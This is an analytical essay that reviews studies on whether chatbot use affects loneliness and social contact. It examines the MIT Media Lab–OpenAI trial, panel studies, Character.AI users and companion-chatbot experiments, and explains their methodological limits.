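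Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) did the reverse of Zhao and colleagues' experiment by adding AI use. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, they asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, about 20 times as many as the ChatGPT experiment, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those who talked to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, ate dinner alone more often, and spent less time with friends and family.

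Loneliness rose in the trial that added AI and fell in the one that took it away, but the two trials involved different uses of AI. The French participants were told to talk about personal matters, which Zhao and colleagues' participants seldom did. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving people less inclined to go out or call someone. That could plausibly explain the effect of using AI for companionship, but hardly the effect of asking it to fix a spreadsheet. An experiment that truly reversed the ChatGPT one would give AI to people who don't yet use it, for ordinary tasks, and follow them long enough for habits to form.

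## The four-week ChatGPT trial and the problem of heavy users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The researchers decided how people used ChatGPT but not how much, so the trial can't show that heavy use makes people lonely, although several news stories presented it as evidence of that.

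### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

Participants received a new ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day, in return for $100. The 981 people who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Chance decided how each person communicated with ChatGPT:

- by text
- by voice, with ChatGPT instructed to be formal and efficient
- by voice, with ChatGPT instructed to be lively and to reflect the user's emotions

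The trial also randomly assigned what participants talked about. A third got a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on a treasured memory. Another third got a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about anything. Combining the three modes with the three kinds of conversation gave nine groups of about 109 people each.

The researchers measured loneliness with an eight-question version of the UCLA scale and socialising with the six-question Lubben scale. They also measured emotional dependence, which includes intense longing, and problematic use, which means signs of addiction to ChatGPT such as preoccupation and loss of control.

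The Lubben scale's questions are about family and friends, so a participant who stopped talking to colleagues would get the same score as before unless they counted those colleagues as friends.

### No clear difference between the groups

Neither the mode (text or voice) nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness or socialising, according to the paper's October 2025 revision. People who discussed treasured memories with a lively-voiced chatbot ended up about as lonely as people who typed questions about budgeting. These comparisons are the trial's best evidence because the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

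The groups may still have differed. Each mode had about 327 people, and comparing two groups that size could easily miss a difference of 0.1 SD. That is as large as the fall in loneliness when Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using ChatGPT.

Many people also dropped out. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in the team's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, that 2,539 people joined, so fewer than two in five finished. Finishing meant completing every main survey, having at least ten conversations in the assigned mode and never missing more than three daily surveys in a row. The smallest of the nine groups still had 99 people at the end, so no condition lost far more people than the others. But people who disliked talking to a chatbot every day had probably dropped out of all nine groups.

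A bigger limitation is that every group used ChatGPT. On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the four weeks than at the start. Without a group that carried on as usual, we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. People may have stayed in because the weather got worse, or those who joined during a lonely spell may have been getting over it. The similarity between the groups doesn't show that ChatGPT was harmless either, since all nine ways of using it could have done the same amount of harm, or good. Phang and colleagues say they would add a group without a chatbot if they ran the trial again. Fréget and colleagues' later French trial included such a group but tested only personal conversations.

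### Why the first version found more

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent on ChatGPT than people who used text, although these advantages shrank with heavy use. It also reported that people assigned personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

Fang and colleagues estimated these differences while holding daily use constant, in effect comparing people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time. This can undo the benefit of randomisation, because the assigned condition may itself affect how long people use it.

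Suppose the lively voice keeps ordinary people chatting for ten minutes a day, while only the loneliest people in the text group chat for that long. Among ten-minute users, the voice group will then be less lonely than the text group, even if neither voice nor text affects loneliness. The conditions may have affected use in the trial, since the lively voice with a free choice of topic was the most common condition among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most.

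The researchers could also only estimate how long people used ChatGPT. For both voice and text, they counted the gap between two messages if it was under a minute, and otherwise counted 15 seconds. Phang and colleagues checked this method against the actual length of voice conversations and found that it tended to underestimate use. They note that it may also miss time people spent composing long typed messages, so people with the same estimated time may have used ChatGPT for different lengths of time.

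In the revised version, Fang and colleagues compared the groups as randomly assigned and left daily use out of the main comparison. The differences in loneliness were no longer significant, though a borderline result (p = 0.05) still suggested that personal conversations reduced dependence. The change matters for people who use AI at work, because OpenAI had said in its summary of the research that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. The revised comparison gives that claim much less support.

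### The people who used it more

Participants could use their accounts for as long as they liked beyond the daily five minutes. Most did little more than the minimum, but a few went far beyond it. Those who used ChatGPT more ended the four weeks lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use, whichever condition they were in.

Time spent with ChatGPT correlated only modestly with the change in socialising (−0.217), accounting for less than 5% of the variation. The link with loneliness seems weaker still. When Phang and colleagues sorted participants into ten groups by time spent, they described a trend towards less socialising, more dependence and more problematic use, but not towards greater loneliness.

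This result deserves less weight than the comparison between the nine groups, because the trial randomly assigned features such as the lively voice but not how long people spent talking to it. Participants chose that themselves, perhaps because they were bored, curious or had no one else to talk to. On this question, the trial is therefore equivalent to a four-week survey.

To randomise the amount of use, the researchers would have had to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

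### A difference with no effect behind it

An example shows how large a misleading difference can be. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are lonely. Sixty per cent of the lonely people become heavy users of a chatbot, perhaps because they have empty evenings to fill, and so do 20% of everyone else. The chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
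| Lonely | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not lonely | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |
| Share who are lonely | 56% | 18% | 30% |

Heavy users are about three times as likely to be lonely as light users (56% versus 18%), even though the chatbot has had no effect on loneliness. A survey of a million people would produce the same percentages and only make the researchers more confident in them.

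Measuring loneliness before the trial starts lets researchers compare lonely heavy users with lonely light users. In the table's example, everyone in both groups is still lonely at the end, so the difference disappears. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, so their result must be at least slightly more informative than the one in the table.

But the adjustment is only as good as the questionnaire. Suppose the chatbot still has no effect, but the questionnaire puts one person in ten, at random, in the wrong category each time. Among people who scored as lonely at the start, 84% of heavy users and 63% of light users would score as lonely at the end. The groups differ because most of these heavy users really were lonely, while a third of the light users had been misclassified. Real questionnaires have more than two categories, but answers that depend partly on the person's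 mood that day cause the same problem.

Adjusting for starting scores also can't account for changes after the first survey. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT every night and finish the month lonely. Because their starting score was normal, the analysis would link their loneliness to their heavy use, even though the break-up caused both. A single starting score also can't show whether someone was already becoming lonelier before the trial. For example, someone who has just lost a job may have more time for a chatbot while gradually losing touch with former colleagues.

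### How much selection was there?

The trial provides direct evidence of selection, because people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT more. But the correlation was only −0.09, much weaker than the pattern in the example, so how much people socialised at the start accounted for less than 1% of the variation in use.

Heavy users' slightly lower starting scores don't explain why their socialising then fell. Low starting scores tended to rise slightly, and high ones tended to fall. Phang and colleagues suggest this may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more typical ones. For example, someone who answers the first survey after a week in bed with flu will probably have seen more friends by the next one. Regression to the mean should therefore have raised heavy users' scores a little, if anything.

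So the link between heavy use and less socialising needs some other explanation. ChatGPT may have taken up time or made people less inclined to call a friend. Or events during the month, such as a break-up, may have changed both ChatGPT use and socialising. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Questioning people repeatedly over a year can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use tends to rise first. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that the effect depends simply on time spent using AI, since people who used it for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping.

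### From a correlation to a headline

In the summary of the first version, Fang and colleagues wrote that higher daily use "correlated with" greater loneliness. Nolan (2025) quotes that sentence in *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, a headline that suggests ChatGPT is the cause. The MIT Media Lab's website lists similar coverage. *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* adds almost at once that lonely people may simply be more likely to seek out a chatbot. In an interview titled *Study finds extensive AI chatbot use can deepen feelings of loneliness*, Fang describes the answer so far as complicated.

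*Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers the same research with the opposite headline in its subtitle, that ChatGPT may ease loneliness but increase dependence. Both headlines have a basis in the data. Participants as a whole became less lonely over the four weeks, but those who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier than those who used it least. Neither finding shows that ChatGPT affected loneliness, because the trial had no group without a chatbot and didn't randomly assign how much people used it.

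According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang, one of the researchers, warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people, because the trial had no group without chatbots and didn't control the time people spent using them as a main factor. OpenAI also said the design couldn't establish whether longer use caused the worse outcomes.

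### OpenAI's heaviest voice users

Alongside the trial, Phang and colleagues studied people who were already using ChatGPT as they chose. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected it to encourage emotional use. They put anyone who ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on any one day into a heavy-user group and followed them for the rest of the study. They compared this group with a random sample of the feature's other users.

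To protect privacy, a language model rather than a human checked more than 3 million conversations for signs such as seeking emotional support or treating ChatGPT as a friend. Heavy users showed every sign more often, and some more than twice as often. But among roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most showed any given sign rarely or never. A small minority showed some of the signs in more than half of their conversations.

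Over about three months, the signs mostly stayed level or became less common, but they became more common for a few users. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in these users' lives caused the increase. Some of the decreases could again be regression to the mean, since people entered the group on a day when they had used voice mode exceptionally heavily.

The team also surveyed 4,076 users in November 2024, of whom 1,743 were heavy voice users and 2,333 came from the comparison group. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. People chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones. None of the 11 questions measured loneliness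 or contact with other people, so the survey provides little evidence about heavy users' social lives.

Comparing the two studies gives the most useful evidence about cause. Among ordinary users, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text ones. But when people were randomly assigned to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that they showed more emotion with voice. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Similarly, lonely people may choose to use ChatGPT more, which could explain the link between loneliness and heavy use, but no one has yet tested this by randomly assigning how much people use it.

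### Five minutes and a working day

Some readers took the trial as a warning about AI at work. The headline of The Star's *OpenAI says using ChatGPT can make you lonelier* also asks whether people should limit their use of AI at work, and the article answers "probably not", at least for now. It says Microsoft's Copilot is unlikely to harm workplace friendships in the way that talking to ChatGPT at a desk for eight hours might. It also suggests that more AI at work could turn many more people into "power users".

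Participants in the trial used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day. The heaviest user spent 27.65 minutes a day, less than 6% of an eight-hour workday. Over the whole four weeks, the average participant used it for about two and a half hours, which a programmer who directs agents all day might reach in one morning. Even if we knew that ChatGPT had caused the trend seen in this range, extending it to 480 minutes a day would be a guess.

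Heavy users in the trial also spent their time with AI differently from people who work with it. Among participants who could talk about anything, the heavier users devoted a larger share of their conversations to small talk. Someone who chats to ChatGPT for 25 minutes in the evening is probably using it partly for company. A programmer with four agents running may spend far longer with AI and never chat to it. The practical topics in the trial came closer to this kind of use, but researchers set them for only a few minutes a day, and the participants had no colleague they would otherwise have asked.

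## Year-long studies: does loneliness or chatbot use come first?

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026, according to a Russian news report, Antipov's *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (2026). A third of them had used AI as a companion. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that those who used it as a friend were lonelier than the rest.

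The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell whether loneliness or AI use came first. They acknowledge that loneliness may lead young people to AI, that AI may affect their social lives, or that other circumstances may explain both. For example, a teenager who lives an hour from the nearest classmate may be lonely, make friends online and talk to a chatbot, all because of the distance. Respondents who had friends they knew only online (37%) were more likely than the others to use AI for company.

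About 93% of the survey's respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if the other 7% all used AI as a companion, nearly four in five companion users would have had such a friendship. AI may still have affected those friendships, but few companion users can have turned to it because they had no friends at all.

### Testing both directions

To find out which comes first, researchers can run a panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, for example in January and again in May. To test whether chatbot use leads to loneliness, they compare people who were equally lonely in January and check whether those who used chatbots more were lonelier by May. To test the reverse, they compare people who used chatbots equally in January and check whether the lonelier ones used them more by May. This *cross-lagged* analysis can find an effect in either direction, in both or in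 neither.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, used four surveys over 12 months to test whether social chatbot use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later use. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, gives the details. The 2,149 adult participants had an average age of 40, and half were from the UK and the rest from the US, Canada and Australia. Every four months, they reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes since the last survey and how emotionally isolated they had felt.

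In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so it is much broader than the companionship use that 4% of US adults reported to Pew.

Folk and Dunn also compared people's answers to the single question on emotional isolation with their chatbot use. Over four months, people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated later. Folk told 404 Media that changes in use had "a small effect on emotional isolation in the future", and that isolation had a similarly small effect on later use.

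He also cautioned against calling this a spiral, because other things in people's lives could be changing at the same time. Small effects are unlikely to produce a spiral anyway, because they shrink quickly with each step. To illustrate, if each effect were 0.1 SD, someone whose chatbot use rose by one SD would be 0.1 SD more isolated four months later, and that extra isolation would raise their use by only 0.01 SD four months after that.

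### Why the two measures disagree

Folk and Dunn also used a broader measure of how socially connected people felt. People who felt less connected used chatbots more four months later, but greater chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that people's emotional isolation changes more easily than their sense of connection. Someone can feel cut off for a few months and still believe they have good friends, and Dunn wouldn't expect chatbot use to change that belief. People's answers on connection also change little from one survey to the next, which leaves less change for chatbot use to explain and makes a small effect easier to miss.

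The disagreement could also mean that the effect on isolation isn't real. The finding rests on a single question, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions. The more analyses researchers try, the more likely one is to produce a positive result by chance.

A significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on the other also don't prove that chatbot use affects the two differently. The estimates might be almost the same size, with one barely reaching statistical significance and the other falling short.

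The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse, because the finding appears with both measures. It also adds to the concern that lonelier participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial may have chosen to use the chatbot more.

Both of Folk and Dunn's measures are about feelings, not time spent with others, so they can't show whether chatbot use displaces time with other people.

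### Comparing people with themselves

In an ordinary cross-lagged analysis, as in the four-week trial's adjustment for starting scores, one unusual answer can make a lasting difference between people look like a change. Suppose Maya is usually lonely and talks to a chatbot most evenings, while Tom is seldom lonely and hardly ever uses one. If Maya answers the January survey after a good week, her loneliness score may be as low as Tom's, and its return to her usual level by May will look like an effect of the chatbot.

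To avoid this, researchers can compare each person with their own average. They would ask whether Maya is lonelier than usual after months when she uses the chatbot more than usual. Tom's lower loneliness and other lasting differences between them, such as shyness or living alone, then don't affect the result. The usual method, called a *random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, needs at least three surveys.

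This model also needs suitable data. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed Chinese students three times, but the model failed to converge, meaning the software couldn't settle on stable estimates. The study used an ordinary cross-lagged analysis instead. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third. But those who felt more supported also became more anxious about dealing with people, and this anxiety predicted greater loneliness later. Lasting differences between students could explain some of these results.

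Comparing people with themselves still doesn't rule out events that change both loneliness and chatbot use, such as a break-up. Folk and Dunn asked about several such events, including moving house, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent. People felt less connected after a break-up but didn't use chatbots more, so break-ups are a less likely explanation for the link between chatbot use and isolation. Events the researchers didn't ask about, such as losing touch with a friend or starting to work from home, might still explain it.

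General trends can mislead in a similar way. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Pfeifer and Mehl analysed sound recordings from 22 studies and estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 every year between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. If conversation has continued to decline while chatbot use has grown, many people will show both changes even if neither caused the other. This is less of a problem for Folk and Dunn's study, because average social use of chatbots didn't change significantly during it.

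### A year on Character.AI

The most informative year-long study on human contact followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, from fictional heroes to romantic partners. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 US adults and questioned 439 of them again about a year later on average. The team included Dora Zhao and Robert Kraut, who also worked on the ChatGPT deactivation experiment.

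The researchers measured chatbot use in three ways. "Interaction intensity" combined time spent chatting, how far chatbots had become part of a person's routine, and how much the person would miss them. The other two were companionship use and self-disclosure, or willingness to share personal things with a chatbot. The researchers measured well-being by averaging the answers to six questions, only one of which was about loneliness.

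People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. People who used them more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that chatbot use displaces time with people.

The table shows the links between chatbot use and each outcome at the second survey. Each number is how many standard deviations (SDs) higher or lower the outcome was for each extra SD of chatbot use. An asterisk marks a result that is unlikely to be due to chance.

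| Chatbot use at the second survey | Time with people in person | Well-being, through time with people | Well-being, apart from time with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17* | −0.02* | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14* | −0.02* | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15* | −0.02* | −0.05 |

Each figure in the third column is the product of two associations. For example, each extra SD of intensity went with 0.17 SD less time with people, and each extra SD of time with people went with about 0.15 SD higher well-being. Multiplying these gives between 0.02 and 0.03 SD lower well-being for each extra SD of intensity.

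These numbers are small. Each extra SD of intensity at the first survey predicted 0.43 SD more intensity at the second. Multiplying all three links suggests that someone one SD higher in intensity at the start would have only about 0.01 SD lower well-being a year later by this route.

The figures in the table suggest that lower in-person contact explains only a quarter to a third of each link between chatbot use and well-being, although the paper's summary says it "mainly explained" them. The rest of each link, shown in the last column, is not statistically significant, but it could still be real, because the study may have had too few people to distinguish it from chance.

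### Everything important was measured at the end

A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only in the second survey, so they can show that heavier users had less contact than lighter users, but not that anyone's contact fell. Some of the heavier users may have spent little time with people before they tried Character.AI.

The later measure of chatbot use and the final measure of well-being came from the same survey. The researchers assume that chatbot use reduces contact, which then reduces well-being. But people with few others to see may turn to a chatbot, or depression may make someone both withdraw from friends and spend more time online. Either would produce the same negative link between chatbot use and contact, so the analysis can't show which explanation is right.

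Chatbot use at the start came before later well-being, so the link between them is a better test. The link was between −0.03 and −0.04 for the three measures, and none could be distinguished from zero. This doesn't show that chatbots were harmless, because the analysis had already accounted for chatbot use at the second survey. If heavy use in the first month harms people only because they keep it up all year, the harm would appear in the link between well-being and use at the second survey. But those were measured at the same time, so that link could run in either direction.

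Zhang and colleagues tried to check how much the timing mattered by simulating people's chatbot use between the two surveys, mixing each person's earlier and later answers in different proportions. Chatbot use was still linked to lower well-being in every mix, but the link weakened as they gave the earlier answers more weight. We would expect this pattern if low well-being led people to use chatbots, if something recent had affected both, or if chatbots lowered well-being only while people used them heavily. The simulation can't show which explanation is right, because it adds no information about what happened between the surveys.

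Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people at least three times, asking each time about chatbot use, contact with others and well-being. They could then check whether people who used chatbots more than usual in the spring saw less of others by the summer, and whether their well-being fell by the autumn.

### The people who didn't come back

Panels also lose people. Of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of theirs.

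The researchers couldn't contact most of those people, because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. Nearly all of the roughly 480 people who remained answered the second survey.

But the people who returned still differed from those who didn't. They had used chatbots less intensively at the start, had lower well-being, and were more likely to be single. This can make changes over time look larger than they are. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who answered the second. Some of that gap must come from happier participants having left, rather than from a fall in satisfaction over the year of chatbot use.

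Dropout can also distort the link between chatbot use and well-being. Happy people and heavy users were both less likely to return, so the study was especially likely to lose happy heavy users. With fewer of them in the sample, heavy use would look worse for people than it is.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being and chatbot use at the start, which should remove much of this distortion. They also used a *Heckman correction*, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly. The correction works best when it includes a factor that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The strongest predictor of returning was how many tasks someone had already completed on Prolific, which doesn't meet that condition very well if people who do a lot of online surveys also spend more time at home alone.

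Neither adjustment can deal with later changes, such as a demanding new job that led someone to give up both Prolific and Character.AI.

### What companionship panels can say about work

Most people who direct coding agents all day are not looking for company, so these panels are only indirect evidence about them. The panels would be more relevant if heavy practical use tended to lead people to use chatbots for company.

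There is a little evidence that heavier chatbot use might lead to more use for companionship. In the Character.AI study, people who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later (0.32 SD for each extra SD of intensity), after accounting for how they had used them before. But the intensity scale includes feeling at ease discussing private matters with chatbots and feeling out of touch without them, so a programmer who runs agents for eight hours a day could score low on both.

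People can use AI for both practical help and companionship. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people in the US and UK who used AI for social purposes. Three-quarters of them named a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as their companion. Those with deeper attachments also valued its practical usefulness, and depth of attachment was only weakly related to loneliness. Because everyone in the sample already used AI socially, the survey can't show how many people who start using AI for practical tasks later use it for companionship.

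The Character.AI study's question about contact is unusually relevant to work because it covered time spent with people in person and included coworkers among its examples. But the highest answer was "more than 3 hours" a day, so an office worker who went from seven hours a day with colleagues to four would have given the same answer both times. The answers could show someone becoming isolated, but not the smaller loss of contact that Anthropic's engineers described.

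### The internet paradox

Zhang and colleagues support the displacement argument partly with *Internet Paradox* (1998), a panel study by Kraut and others. In the mid-1990s, the researchers gave families in Pittsburgh computers and internet access and followed 169 people in 73 households for their first one to two years online. People who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, have smaller social circles, and become lonelier and more depressed. Kraut and colleagues called this a paradox because people used the internet largely to communicate.

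The researchers recorded internet use automatically between the surveys, so they knew that it came before the final measures of loneliness and contact. This was an important advantage over the Character.AI study. But the families chose how much to go online, and the study had no comparison group without the internet.

*Internet Paradox Revisited*, a 2002 follow-up by Kraut and colleagues, reported that the harmful effects had largely disappeared after three years among 208 of the original participants. It also reported on a second group of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or television. In that group, internet use generally went with more social involvement and better well-being. The benefits were greater for extraverts and people with more social support, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse.

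Later research also found benefits. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* followed 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 and over through four surveys between 2011 and 2022, comparing each person with themselves over time. Greater use of the internet for social purposes predicted slightly less loneliness at the next survey (−0.07), but loneliness did not predict later use. The researchers found no evidence that being in regular contact with more people explained the benefit.

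There is some reason to doubt that any harm from chatbots will fade in the same way. The internet probably became better for people's social lives partly because their friends and relatives joined it, but a chatbot user gains no one to talk to when a friend signs up for the same chatbot. In the ChatGPT deactivation experiment, people with older accounts benefited more from stopping, which is some evidence against the harm fading with experience. Still, people may learn when to put the chatbot away, and a study of users in 2024 may be as poor a guide to 2030 as a study of families in 1995 was to 2002.

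## Trials of companion chatbots and what they are compared with

The year-long panel studies couldn't establish whether chatbots make people lonely, because participants chose how much to use them. Trials of companion chatbots assign use at random, but their results still seem to conflict. Loneliness fell in one set of experiments, didn't detectably change in others, and rose in the French trial by Fréget and colleagues. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the people without the chatbot did instead, and in whether researchers measured loneliness straight after a conversation or weeks later.

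### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, compared a chatbot with several other ways of spending 15 minutes. They recruited 601 people online and analysed the results of 227, excluding the rest mainly because they misunderstood a question about the survey or saw through a deception in which a chatbot posed as a person. Before and after the activity, participants rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks a change that is unlikely to be due to chance.

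| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8* |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9* |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1* |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9* |

The chatbot's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with. It did about 12 points better than doing nothing, 4 points better than YouTube, and no better than another person.

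All these comparisons are valid, but each tests something different. People in the "doing nothing" group had to sit without a phone, a pet or anyone to talk to, which is lonelier than most evenings at home. The other person was a stranger doing the same paid task, whom the participant would never meet again, so the chatbot matched a fairly undemanding form of human company. The groups were also small and started at different levels of loneliness, so differences of a few points between them could easily be due to chance.

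### Relief that doesn't build up

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 314 people spend 15 minutes a day for a week talking to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. A comparison group of 362 people only answered the loneliness questions once a day, which took about a minute and a half.

Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points (0.20 SD) during each conversation. After talking to the chatbot, people were also about five points less lonely than the comparison group. This is good evidence of relief, at least immediately after a conversation.

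But the relief had mostly gone by the next day. Over the week, chatbot users averaged 36.6 points before their daily conversations. The comparison group scored 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth, so the chatbot users seem to have started each conversation about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. Loneliness fell over the week among chatbot users, but at least as fast in the comparison group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily questions themselves caring.

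*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, as published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026), describes the result as "momentary reductions" in loneliness. A later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), adds that the benefits do not accumulate from one session to the next.

Even 15 minutes of relief may be worthwhile to someone who is lonely every evening. But the result doesn't show that a week of using a chatbot makes people less lonely in general, which the longer trials tried to measure.

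### Word games, journals and strangers

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 people, of whom 155 finished. Half used Replika, a popular companion app, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The other half played word games such as Wordle for the same amount of time. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", a questionnaire score covering sense of belonging and satisfaction with relationships.

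The study could easily have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation, a trial with about 78 people per group will usually detect only differences of 0.45 SD or more. That is over four times the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when they paid people to give up ChatGPT.

Word games are a useful comparison because they control for time spent alone, typing at a screen. If Replika had made people lonelier than Wordle did, something about the chatbot itself would probably be responsible. But the comparison can't show whether time spent on Replika takes time away from friends, because the same time spent on Wordle would take away just as much.

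The chatbot's one effect was that, after one week and after two, Replika users said they wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, by about half a point on a five-point scale. The difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. Tang and colleagues also found that working with AI made employees want company more, although the AI systems they studied were very different from Replika.

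People who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had helped their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But their social health scores were not significantly related to how humanlike they found it. Some may have credited the chatbot with improving a social life that had hardly changed, simply because they liked it.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a trial with two comparison groups. Its 296 participants were first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted daily with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, some texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

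404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, one of which texted a chatbot called Sam. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting a person or Sam, so the difference can't come from how much they wrote. Those who texted a person were also the most likely to continue after the study ended.

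Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, but two weeks of chatting reduced their loneliness no more than journaling did. In the week-long trial too, feeling better after a conversation did not mean becoming less lonely.

UBC's own account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), reports that the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li thinks the explanation may be that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter.

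De Freitas offers three possible reasons why the human partner did better here, when a stranger and a chatbot came out equal in the 15-minute experiment. The student pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations, and another student might offer a way into a wider circle of friends. These are reasonable objections to a claim that people comfort each other better than chatbots do, message for message. They matter less to someone deciding how to spend an evening, because part of what a person can offer is the chance to meet for lunch or be introduced to their flatmates.

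### Warm chatbots, cold chatbots and life as usual

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied whether it matters how hard a chatbot tries to befriend people. They made five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, by directly adjusting its internal activity. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version and to one topic, either personal matters or British politics. Participants were to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

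The warm versions had no detectable effect on a combined score for loneliness and social connection. The estimated difference between warm and cold was 0.04 SD, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.10, a much more precise result than Guingrich and Graziano's. But everyone in the main trial used an AI, as in the four-week ChatGPT trial, so we can't tell from it whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

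Warmth did affect people's attachment to the AI. At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to four points by the twentieth conversation. People with warm versions were still sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the AI more while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern, and the researchers estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead one more person to show it.

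Whether personal conversations with an AI seem harmful also depends on what they are compared with. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. Kirk and colleagues also ran a separate trial in which 1,506 people had just one conversation with the AI and answered the same questions a month later. Compared with them, people who had discussed politics for a month were better off and people who had discussed personal matters were no worse off, so the gap between the two topics doesn't show that confiding in an AI is bad for people.

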